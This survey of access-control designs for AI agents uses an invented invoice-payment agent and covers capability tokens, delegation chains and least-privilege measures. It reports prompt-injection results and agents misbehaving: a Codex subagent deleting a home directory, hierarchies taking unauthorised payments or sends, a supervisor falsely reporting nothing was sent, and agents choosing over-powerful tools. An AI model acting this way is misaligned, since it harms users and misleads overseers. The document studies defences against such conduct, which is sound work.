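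After a timeout, the host may not know whether an action happened. If the bank doesn't answer the €1,800 request in time, the transfer may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier for every attempt at an operation, so that a service with duplicate detection can recognise a repeat.

Ordinary software usually retries with exactly the same request, but an agent may split the payment into two of €900 or switch to another tool, and the new calls might not have the old identifier. Zhou and Zhang therefore also want the system to keep the original request and its unknown outcome on record until the service confirms what happened. For the invoice agent, the €1,800 should continue to count against the daily budget, and somebody should query the bank before the agent tries again.

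### A token for every call: AgentCap

The bank credential behind the payment tool may be valid for months. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, add a second credential that the agent has to obtain for each action. This is a capability token, a signed and short-lived permission. A payment would go through these steps:

1. The model proposes the payment and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools passes the proposal to a policy engine.
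2. The engine checks the agent. It must not be in a sandbox, and its trust score, a number from 0 to 1, must be high enough.
3. The engine checks the request. The tool must be in the catalogue, the policy must allow the declared intent, and protected arguments must have a trusted source.
4. The engine checks the session. The agent must already hold any tokens that this one depends on, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination.
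5. If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action, resource and intent.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and checks the token's expiry, revocation and remaining number of calls. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match, then forwards the call.

In Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first hold a token for reading the account balance. The recipient is a protected argument, so the agent can't pay an account number that appears only in a forged invoice. If the number is also in a source the policy trusts, such as the supplier register, the payment can proceed.

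The declared intent has the same weakness as a "purpose" attribute, because the model supplies it. The published policy language also has no field for a maximum amount. The company could require the amount to come from a trusted source such as the purchase order, but it would have to enforce the €2,000 ceiling elsewhere.

One false denial, for example over an unusual invoice, could cause the trust score to block a lot of legitimate work. With the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7. The banking policy requires at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal stops them by lowering the score to 0.56. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them in a row before it could make payments again.

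### How AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054.

| Collection and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |
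| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the drop in successful attacks is so large that chance probably didn't cause it.

Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and of the test tasks themselves. They froze the policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attack texts, which makes the security result more credible. But a company's developer has to write the invoice agent's contract before seeing next year's invoices, and would probably leave out more legitimate actions than Suresh and Gao did.

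On AgentDojo without attacks, AgentCap completed 78.4% of tasks and Progent 68.0%. Part of that gap may exist because AgentCap's policies were handwritten, while the language model generated Progent's during the run.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. An invoice agent would be exposed in the same way if its developer protected the supplier number but forgot the payment reference.

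The checks were fast. Over 10,000 repetitions, issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9, or about 0.15 milliseconds together. Waiting for a slow supplier register or a clerk's approval would take far longer.

### Enforcement beneath the agent's own code

A gateway works best when the company knows all the tools in advance, but some agents write new ones while they work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for such agents. The runtime is a library operating system, a layer of system services between the agent's code and the computer's real operating system.

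The checks are at the primitives, which are basic operations such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a registered service. A tool the agent has written can reach these only through a single system call, which goes through the same checks as a call from a built-in tool. If the invoice agent wrote its own `quick_pay` tool, it would gain a new way to request payments but no new permission to make them.

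The runtime carries out an operation only if all of these conditions hold:

- The process that asks is active.
- It holds a capability for the operation and the resource.
- The operation is within any ceiling set for the current task.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the resource budget remains.
- The operation goes through a defined primitive.

A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. This is the logic of intersection again, applied below the tools.

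Zhang uses Git to show why a check on the tool alone can fail. Settings stored in the project can make Git run other programs and can set its network destinations, so blocking a dangerous command-line option may achieve little. Agent libOS replaces free-form Git commands with specific operations. A request to upload code, for example, must name a destination already in the repository's settings, and the runtime checks that destination separately.

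Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks that included attempts to gain extra access through new tools, copied processes and saved states. Agent libOS performed 119 effects, all authorised, and refused no permitted ones. When a simple tool wrapper replaced it, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Zhang built that wrapper without the protections under test, so the result shows what happened without them in these tasks, not how well commercial frameworks perform.

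The scripts also left the approval check at the primitives largely untested. When Zhang removed it, there were still no unauthorised effects among 118, presumably because other checks caught the same attempts. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent completed every task safely, but all used the same model configuration.

Zhang makes no claim about speed and does not claim that the runtime isolates programs as strictly as an operating system's kernel can. A company-approved local tool server still runs as an ordinary program under the host's account. If the payment tool were such a server, the company would also have to confine it through the real operating system.

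### When a credential loses the policy's limits

A check can work correctly and still enforce the wrong rule. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting either. When the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds a valid credential and accepts the message.

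The same can happen to the contract's payment clause. "Pay registered suppliers up to €2,000" might become a bank credential that permits payments in general. The credential would then give the bank no reason to refuse a payment of €9,000 to an unregistered recipient.

Zhou and Zhang give a condition for avoiding this. In slightly simplified notation:

`α(E(M(P))) ⊆ S(P)`

`P` is the approved policy, and `M(P)` is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. `E` gives all the effects those controls allow, `α` describes them in the policy's terms, and `S(P)` is the set of effects the policy permits. The implementation must allow only what the policy permits. The general bank credential fails because it allows "pay €9,000 to an unregistered payee", which isn't in `S(P)`.

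Like AutoCedar's ceilings, the condition doesn't prevent an implementation from blocking legitimate work. For a daily budget, the sets have to contain sequences of payments rather than single payments.

The company can put the limits into the credential, as macaroons do, provided the receiving service checks them. Otherwise, it can enforce the limits at the gateway, which holds the general credential. This fails if the agent can find the credential elsewhere, as an agent did at PocketOS.

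AgentCap appears to have a small gap of this kind. Its policy engine checks the recipient before issuing a token, but the token's listed fields include the action and the resource, not the recipient. The gateway's listed checks also omit the recipient. Someone who could change the recipient after the engine's check might get the altered payment through with a valid token. The guarantee depends on Suresh and Gao's assumption that the wrapper is trustworthy and that attackers can't bypass it. Adding a fingerprint of the arguments to the token and comparing it at the gateway would remove this dependence.

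A program can test Zhou and Zhang's condition only if it has a description of what each tool does. They propose effect contracts, which describe the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. Omitting an effect lets forbidden actions through, as happened with Agenra's batch tool, while listing effects the tool doesn't have causes false denials. An update could make the payment tool send every invoice to an outside analytics firm without changing the tool's name or arguments, so the company using the agent would have to review the contract again before letting the agent use the new version.

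## What changes when an agent acts for a user or hands work to another agent?

The invoice agent's three rule layers don't check who gave it a task. Suppose a trainee who is allowed to read invoices but not pay them asks the agent to pay a registered supplier €1,800. All three layers permit the payment, so it goes through. The trainee has made the agent a confused deputy without a forged invoice.

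The company can prevent this by adding the user's own permissions as a fourth layer. If `U` contains the requests that this user may make without an agent, then:

`effective permissions = O ∩ A ∩ C ∩ U`

The trainee's payment now fails. A clerk with a €1,000 limit can use the agent to pay up to that amount. A finance manager who may pay up to €50,000 can pay only up to €2,000 through the agent, because that is the contract's limit.

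### Impersonation and delegation

The decision point can apply all four layers only if a request identifies both the user and the agent. Under impersonation, the host passes on the user's own access token, so other systems can't tell the agent from the person. If the finance manager's agent works this way, the rules for agents don't apply to its requests. It could pay €50,000 or open the payroll, and the log would record the action as hers.

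Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and each request identifies both the agent and the party it acts for. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat described a demonstration in which a user called Bob, who belongs to the finance and administration departments, asks for documents through an agent with access to finance and engineering. Finance is the only department they share.

| Document | Bob directly | Bob through the agent |
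|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | No | No |
| Financial report | Yes | Yes |
| Administrative policies | Yes | No |
| HR guidelines | No | No |
| Summary of a staff meeting (public) | Yes | Yes |

Bob can open three of the five documents himself and two through the agent. Another agent in the demonstration has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the HR guidelines either, because he doesn't have permission to open them.

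In this design, a separate policy engine, not the agent, holds the tokens and checks permissions, so a company can deploy the same program twice with different permissions. Losing access to the administrative policies is harmless if Bob wanted a summary of the financial report, but if he wanted the policies summarised, it is a false denial and he needs a different agent.

### When no user is present

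A timer might start the invoice agent at night without a user's request. Red Hat's demonstration refuses every request that has no user behind it, which would stop all overnight payments. Leaving out the user layer for these runs would be worse. It repeats the mistake of treating a missing contract as no restriction, and would let the clerk with the €1,000 limit get an €1,800 payment through by scheduling it for the night.

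A run with no user present can still use a person's authority. The head of accounts payable could delegate hers to night runs in advance, until a set date and only for payments up to €500. The decision point would then use her permissions as `U` and also apply the limits of the delegation. If she leaves the company, the night runs stop until somebody else takes responsibility for them.

For unattended runs, the company could instead replace the user layer with a separate policy. The decision point must then refuse requests if that policy is missing. Either way, the scheduler, not the language model, must report what kind of run it is.

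### Handing work to another agent

When an agent passes part of its work to another, the usual rule is that the delegate's permissions must be a subset of the delegator's:

`P(delegate) ⊆ P(delegator)`

The host can guarantee this by granting the delegate only those permissions that the delegator holds and wants to pass on, and that the delegate's own contract allows. Macaroons enforce the same rule through cryptography, and InterSAGE enforces it for sessions between companies. In Red Hat's version, the token lists the user and every agent in the chain, and the policy engine allows only what all of them are permitted to do.

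Suppose the invoice agent hands Monday's payments to a batch agent, which asks a checking agent to look at one doubtful invoice again.

| Agent | May read | May pay |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Invoices and purchase orders | Registered suppliers, up to €2,000 |
| Batch agent | Monday's invoices and their purchase orders | Suppliers on those invoices, up to €2,000 |
| Checking agent | One invoice and its purchase order | Nobody |

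The batch agent's limit here is still €2,000 even if its own contract, written for other work, allows payments of €4,000. If the clerk with the €1,000 limit started the run, the limit is €1,000 for both the invoice agent and the batch agent. A forged invoice that misleads the checking agent can't make that agent pay anyone, but the agent's report could still mislead the batch agent.

The subset rule doesn't limit how much agents can spend in total. If the invoice agent passes its whole daily budget of €12,000 to each of three batch agents, each satisfies the rule, but together they can spend €36,000 a day. The company has to divide the budget between the agents or have them all draw on one shared counter.

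The rule also doesn't suit every hand-off. The invoice agent isn't allowed to register suppliers, but it could sensibly ask the purchasing department's agent to consider registering one. The purchasing agent couldn't then register the supplier, because permissions are intersected along the chain. If the purchasing agent uses its own authority instead, the invoice agent can bring about something it has no permission to do. That is acceptable only if the purchasing agent, or a person, independently decides whether to approve the request.

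### Delegation as an addition to existing rules

A company that already has access rules for its staff doesn't have to rewrite them for agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a framework from June 2026, add delegation to relationship-based access control, which stores permissions as facts about how people and resources are connected. For the invoice agent, the facts might be:

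```
invoices    viewer      clerk
clerk       delegatee   invoice-agent   (until 18:00)
session-1   actor       invoice-agent
finance     holder      session-1
invoices    in_scope    finance
```

The first line is the company's existing rule that the clerk may view the invoice folder. The other four are new: the clerk has delegated to the agent until 18:00, the agent is running in a session, the session belongs to the finance scope, and the folder belongs to the same scope. A scope is an area of work, such as a department or project.

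The framework then extends the existing permission:

`can view = human viewers ∪ (agents they delegated to ∩ agents in scope)`

An agent counts as delegated if a chain of `delegatee` facts leads to it, directly or through other agents, from a person who can view the folder. An agent counts as in scope if it has a session in the folder's scope or in a broader scope that contains it. At 18:00 the delegation lapses, so the agent drops out of the intersection and the next check fails. A delegation can also depend on other conditions, such as the network the agent runs in. Extensions of the scheme can limit the number of further hand-offs or require several people to agree.

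Ibrahim and Li prove that the additions leave people's access unchanged. They also prove that an agent has access only when some person has the same access under the original rules, a valid chain of delegations connects that person and the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope.

The words "some person" leave a gap. Suppose the clerk and the payroll manager have both delegated to the invoice agent, and payroll records are also in the finance scope. In the published rules, a session identifies its agent but not its user. A request for payroll records would pass while the agent works for the clerk, because the payroll manager has also delegated to it. Red Hat's check avoids this because the token identifies the user behind each request. A company using the framework could give the agent a separate identity for each user, or add the user to the session and include the user in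 the check.

The scheme also specifies whom an agent acts for more precisely than what it may do. In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an agent that reads documents. Ibrahim and Li say that malicious text in a document can't make the reading agent change code, because its delegation covers only reading. But a `delegatee` fact doesn't specify a permission, and the rules for viewing and editing both use the same chain. If Alice can edit a folder in that scope, the reading agent apparently can too, unless a condition on the delegation prevents it. Their proof shows that authority traces back to a person, but not that it narrows along the chain. They leave a formal treatment of that narrowing to future work.

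The extra facts slow the checks only moderately. On generated data with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 facts, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The mean rose more than the median, to as much as 2.2 times its value without the additions, because a few checks in the largest models were slow.

### How often agents overstep a user's request

Even when a request is linked to the right user, permissions don't record what the user asked for. The clerk is allowed to pay suppliers, but today she wants the agent only to prepare a batch of payments for her to review. All four layers would still let the agent pay the suppliers.

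*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with access to the whole file system. The subset rule limits a delegate to the permissions its delegator holds, so the subagent satisfied the rule if the delegating agent also had that access. A delegator's permissions may go far beyond what the user meant to allow.

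Their benchmark measures how often this kind of thing happens without an attacker. It contains 600 invented office tasks from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved for later approval, and the agents have the tools for both throughout. In one task, similar to the invoice agent's job, the agents must compare pending payments with purchase orders and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payment until the user approves it.

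Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of peers and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among workers. They also tested one network and one hierarchy whose agents had specialised roles. The table shows results for the structures without specialised roles, averaged over five models.

| Structure | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
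| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervision, two workers | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels, four workers | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of supervision raised task completion by half a point and unauthorised actions by eight points. The number of agents alone doesn't explain the increase in unauthorised actions, since eight agents working as peers did no worse than two.

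But the structures differed in other ways too. With DeepSeek's model, a three-level hierarchy made about 90 tool calls per task and eight peers made about 15, so the hierarchy had many more chances to go wrong. Workers in the hierarchies were also instructed to finish their part with all relevant tools, and supervisors to use any remaining useful tool before they answered. Peers had no such instruction, and the single agent's prompt included a reminder to stay within what the user had asked for. The result is therefore good evidence about these hierarchies, but weaker evidence that supervision itself causes the problem.

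### Where the restriction gets lost

Xu and colleagues also had a language model read the messages between agents and judge whether the user's restriction had been lost. Across all runs without a defence, 88% of the losses occurred at the first hand-off. In one run, the agents had to prepare a child's immunisation record for a nurse to review before anyone sent it to a school. The top supervisor correctly passed on the restriction, but a supervisor below it forwarded an empty message, and two workers each sent the record. The top supervisor then reported that nothing had been sent.

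Lost restrictions don't explain most of the violations, though. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level hierarchies, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost restriction in only 1.3%. In a validation set, the judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people had marked, far too few to explain the difference. In most of these runs, the agents presumably received the restriction and broke it anyway. A check on the payment tool would have helped in those cases, unlike better hand-off messages.

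OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. It lost the restriction in 44.7% of runs with several agents but took unauthorised actions in only 0.6%. When Sol led a team of smaller GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the rate of unauthorised actions in hierarchies rose to 24.9%, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. A company that tests each model separately would miss this increase. Sol's own figures seem to come from 200 tasks per structure instead of the stated 600, because 715 losses at a rate of 44.7% imply about 1,600 runs over eight structures.

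### Two ways to keep the restriction

Xu and colleagues tested two defences in which a separate model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule sets what a call may cover and whether it may happen now, only after approval, or never. In the payment task, the agents may draft the batch now but need approval to issue a payment.

The first defence, called Source, stores these rules outside the agents' conversation and checks every call against them. The second, called Chain, sends a copy of them with each hand-off. A model narrows the copy to fit the subtask, and ordinary code discards any change that would widen it. Chain is therefore a strict version of the subset rule.

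| Models | Unauthorised actions with no defence | With Source | With Chain | Change in completed tasks with Source | With Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
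| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but with Qwen it also blocked 54.5% of the calls the work required. The model that narrowed the rules was given the subtask but not the user's original request, and it couldn't predict what later agents would need. Once it had removed a permission, the subset rule prevented any agent further down the chain from getting it back.

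Source is probably safer than it looks in the table. The test had no live user, so a program approved every request for confirmation, including those for reserved actions. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results with every confirmation refused, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8. The agents had no chance to change their plans after a refusal, so completion might be somewhat higher in a real session.

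Each combination of task, structure, model and defence ran only once, so small differences mean little. For the invoice agent, the result supports keeping the clerk's instruction at the decision point as a fifth layer, valid for one task. A prepare-only instruction would then also bind the batch and checking agents, whatever the invoice agent told them.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

Agents that each stay within their own limits can together do something that none of them could do alone. Under separation of duty, the company has one agent register suppliers and another pay them, but a forger can try to mislead both. If this works, the supplier agent registers the forger, and the invoice agent finds that the supplier is registered and pays €1,800. Neither agent exceeds its permissions or passes any to the other, so the subset rule does not apply.

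Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a method for finding such groups before they act. He represents the company as a tree of divisions, departments and resources. The distance between two different resources is:

`d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)`

`D` is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company at depth 0, and `F` is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Two sensitive resources in different departments of one division might have `D = 1` and `F = 1.75`, which gives a distance of about 0.22. If they are in different divisions, `D` is 0 and the distance is about 0.88.

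One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws a link between them when their permissions also span at least a chosen distance. He then looks for three patterns among linked agents, including those linked through others:

- An agent can approve another's access and can also influence it. The supplier agent fits this pattern, because registering a supplier unlocks payments to it and the invoice agent reads the register.
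- An agent can influence the one that approves its access. The invoice agent would fit if it could send the supplier agent messages urging it to register somebody.
- Influence connects agents whose combined permissions cover areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as payroll and external email.

A system has "least autonomy" if it contains none of these patterns, if somebody has explicitly allowed every link, and if no agent's reach is too wide. An agent's reach includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or indirectly.

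### Can limits on single agents prevent it?

Suppose a company approves each agent by looking only at that agent's permissions. If it accepts one agent that registers suppliers and another that pays them, it will accept both together, because neither decision takes the other agent into account. It can prevent this combination only by refusing one of the two jobs to every agent, which would also block harmless uses of that job.

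Parisel's example shows that a stricter numerical limit wouldn't help. It has two pairs of agents with the same figures, and in both pairs the first agent can influence the second through a shared queue.

| | Span of each agent's own permissions | Span including agents it can influence | Dangerous pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | No |
| Second pair | 0.055 and 0.219 | 0.219 and 0.219 | Yes |

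The pairs differ because an entry in the second pair's queue can release access to a protected file. Any limit on these spans that allows the first pair also allows the second. The example's limit is 0.5, so all four agents are well within it.

Looking at pairs of agents helps only if the method links them. In the example, it draws links at a distance of about 0.22 or more. If the supplier register and the payment system are both in the finance department, their distance under the same figures is only about 0.055. Assuming neither agent has permissions elsewhere, the method draws no link and misses the supplier fraud. A lower threshold would catch it but would also add many ordinary links that somebody has to review.

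The method raises false alarms too. It assumes that an agent can use everything held by the agents it influences, much like Miller and Shapiro's cautious bound on what might be possible. Under that assumption, splitting reading and paying between two agents achieves little if they can communicate. Yet CapScope stopped most attacks by giving communicating agents separate permissions. Parisel presents the results as configurations to review, not as proof that agents will misuse them. He hasn't tested the method on a real company, and it doesn't account for the order of events.

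A decision point can use the order of events. The company could add a rule that refuses payment to any supplier registered by an agent until a clerk has confirmed the registration. This rule applies to one agent's request, but it depends on a record of what other agents have done. It would stop the fraud as long as the register records who added each supplier and no agent can change that entry. Someone has to think of the combination of actions before writing such a rule, and Parisel's patterns are useful for finding candidates.

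## How close does the combination come to least privilege in practice?

The finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay one invoice for €640. To do this, the agent needs to read the invoice and its purchase order and make one payment to one supplier. While it works, it can also read every other invoice and purchase order and pay any registered supplier up to €2,000. If a misleading document gets it to pay a different registered supplier €1,900, every rule layer will permit the payment.

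Intersection only sets an upper bound on what the agent can do, because nothing in `O ∩ A ∩ C` depends on the task.

### Measuring the gap

Let `E` be the agent's effective permissions during a run, and `N` the permissions that the task needs. The gap has two parts:

```
excess permissions:   E − N   (held but not needed)
missing permissions:  N − E   (needed but not held)
```

Each missing permission causes a false denial when the agent tries to use it. Under exact least privilege, both sets are empty. Dividing the size of the first set by the size of `E`, and the size of the second by the size of `N`, gives two rates.

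In the following invented log, the agent works on four days. The combined rules give it the same three permissions each day: read invoices, read purchase orders and make payments.

| Run | Task | Permissions needed | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay the €640 invoice | Read invoices, read purchase orders, pay | None | None |
| 2 | Look for duplicate invoices | Read invoices | Read purchase orders, pay | None |
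| 3 | Ask a supplier for an order number | Read invoices, email suppliers | Read purchase orders, pay | Email suppliers |
| 4 | Prepare payments for a clerk to review | Read invoices, read purchase orders | Pay | None |

Over the four runs, the agent held 12 permissions but didn't need five of them, an excess rate of 42%. The tasks needed eight permissions and the agent lacked one, so the false-denial rate is 12.5%.

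Run 1 looks perfect only because the count treats "pay" as a single permission. The contract's daily budget allowed the agent to pay out €12,000 a day, or €48,000 in total, while the tasks needed €640. Measured in euros, 98.7% of its spending permission was excess. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count the same units.

### Why tests need matched cases

An agent with no permissions has no excess permissions, so a company has to look at both rates together. Similarly, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only attacks.

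Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, solve this by testing in pairs. Each pair contains a forbidden action and a similar action that the task requires. For the invoice agent, two registered suppliers could each send an invoice for €640, only one of which matches a purchase order. The agent should be able to pay the first supplier but not the second. The score for a pair is:

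`C = (1 − D) × A`

`D` is 1 if the forbidden action goes through, and `A` is 1 if the required action succeeds. The tester calculates `C` for each pair, then averages the results. Suppose a checker refuses both payments in half the pairs and allows both in the other half. It blocks half the fraudulent payments and completes half the required ones, but its `C` is zero in every pair because it never distinguishes between the two.

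Zhang and colleagues found that a review based only on data type withheld most of the forbidden values but scored zero on `C`, because the required values were of the same type. When the review identified the particular record and ordinary code enforced the decision, `C` rose to about 99%.

Another of their experiments split a protected record among several agents. Checks on the separate pieces let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while a check on the combined pieces let through none. Both versions completed 459 of the 480 required actions, so the combined check blocked more forbidden actions without reducing the number of required actions completed.

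A benchmark's measure of usefulness can mislead. In 24 tool-use scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, runtime checks reduced successful attacks from 21 to zero and raised the number of tasks counted as useful from nine to 21. But the agent made the exact call the task required in only five scenarios, with or without the checks. In a calendar example, the agent created the right event both times, but without the checks it also forwarded a private email, so the benchmark counted the task as a failure.

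These scenarios are mostly constructed, and the 99% result counts only word-for-word leaks. The method is more widely useful than the figures, because a company can write matched pairs for its own agents.

### Where tighter limits can come from

There are several ways to bring `E` closer to `N`. They would leave the agent with different permissions while it pays the €640 invoice.

| Source of the limits | What the agent could pay | Main weakness |
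|---|---|---|
| A contract written by the developer | Any registered supplier, up to €2,000 | One contract has to cover every kind of run |
| A contract inferred from past use | Suppliers it has paid before, up to the largest amount each has received | Past use can be too narrow, or include mistakes |
| Permissions computed from the task | This supplier, €640, once | The task text can be ambiguous or forged |
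| Permissions withdrawn after use | Nothing, once the bank has confirmed the payment | Withdrawal can come too early, and can't undo what has happened |

Developers have little reason to write tight contracts, because only missing permissions cause failures they have to fix. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Contracts for agents may well be looser still, because agents' tasks vary, while most conventional workflows do the same thing on every run.

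Inferring the contract from a log avoids relying on the developer's guesses. The company could review a year of payments and keep only the permissions that the agent used. But the agent would be unable to pay a supplier that sends its first invoice in January. The decision point also refused every attempt to email suppliers, so the log of successful calls contains no such emails, and the inferred contract would omit a permission the job needs.

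A log shows what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one is enough. Across 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time, and temporary tool failures made this more common. If an agent has used an administrator's tool to look up supplier addresses all year, a contract inferred from its log will let it keep that tool. An undetected fraud in the log would also count as normal use.

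Parkinson and colleagues propose using the log only to make suggestions. The system would suggest that the owner make a temporary permission permanent if an agent has repeatedly needed it, and remove permissions that nobody has used. They point out that regular use shows a need for a permission, but not that holding it permanently is safe.

### Noyan's task-based permissions

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can estimate the required permissions before each run. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this idea in September 2026. His system is another intersection, this time of three layers:

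- The role layer is a fixed list of permissions for each department.
- The task layer is a classifier, a program that estimates from the task description how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate.
- The policy layer removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs. Outside the data and analytics department, for example, an agent that can read databases loses its permission to make web requests.

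The dataset contains 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, out of 15. An earlier study found that the labels agreed very closely with an independent expert's. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of 31. The table shows how much of this weight each combination of layers removed on average.

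| Layers | Risk weight removed |
|---|---|
| Role | 27.9% |
| Task | 84.2% |
| Role and task | 84.4% |
| Role, task and policy | 84.4% |

The tasks need some permissions, so even a perfect classifier could have removed at most about 86% of the original permission weight. Noyan's result is close to that limit. With the role and task layers together, an agent kept an average weight of 4.85, of which 0.53 was unnecessary, giving a weighted excess rate of about 11%. By the same calculation, the rate with the role layer alone is roughly 80%.

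However, removing a permission that a task needs also improves the score on this measure. The role layer's extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two such mistakes. In total, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be left without a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 over the 15 permissions. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. He also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, as the classifier. At comparable settings, it left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for his own classifier, but gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23%.

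A company could ask users to approve any missing permissions, but this is a weak safeguard if they approve almost everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

Better classifiers may not help much, because Noyan's permissions are broad. `database_read` alone accounted for 25% of all unnecessary grants, and he suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. The invoice agent's "pay" permission is also too broad. A perfect classifier would withhold it during the search for duplicates, but when the task is to pay €640, it would grant permission to pay anybody the other layers allow.

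### When the other layers fail

The policy layer added nothing in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore also tested the layer without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier. In that test, the layer reduced the risk weight of three departments' permissions by 11.5–13.6% and had no effect on the other three. But it blocked 6–31% of the legitimate tasks in the three affected departments.

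Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. The policy layer removed it anyway because the department's list contained both. Noyan proposes blocking one permission of a pair only after an agent has used the other. This would probably avoid most of these false denials, but he hasn't tested it.

Every task in the test was legitimate, so the result shows how much permission an agent loses when no attacker has influenced the task description. It doesn't show how often the classifier would withstand an attack, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the description can make the classifier grant too much. The same six departments appear in training and testing, so it is also unclear how well the classifier would work for a new department.

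### Ambiguous and manipulated tasks

An honest task description can still be ambiguous. "Deal with the Meyer invoice" could mean pay it, query it or check whether somebody has already paid it. If the classifier grants permissions for all three, two are probably excess, and if it picks one, it may cause a false denial. For routine payments, the company can avoid this problem by having the finance manager select the invoice in the finance system instead of describing the task in free text. The system already holds the supplier and the amount, so the host could create a permission for exactly one payment of €640, perhaps by adding a caveat to a macaroon.

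Manipulation is harder to prevent if the task description contains text from outside. For example, if a clerk forwards a supplier's email with the note "please handle this", the supplier has written most of the task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) proposes a system, IntentCap, that deals with this by controlling which source may supply each part of a permission. IntentCap distinguishes four sources.

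| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, selected objects, permitted destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The available calls and the scope of their credentials |
| Results and files from the run | Observed values |

In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. One PDF contains hidden text naming an attacker's repository. A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one action, and ordinary code checks it. The repository's name must be traceable to the user's request, so the checker refuses a lease that names the attacker's repository. The PDF may still supply the contents of the tables.

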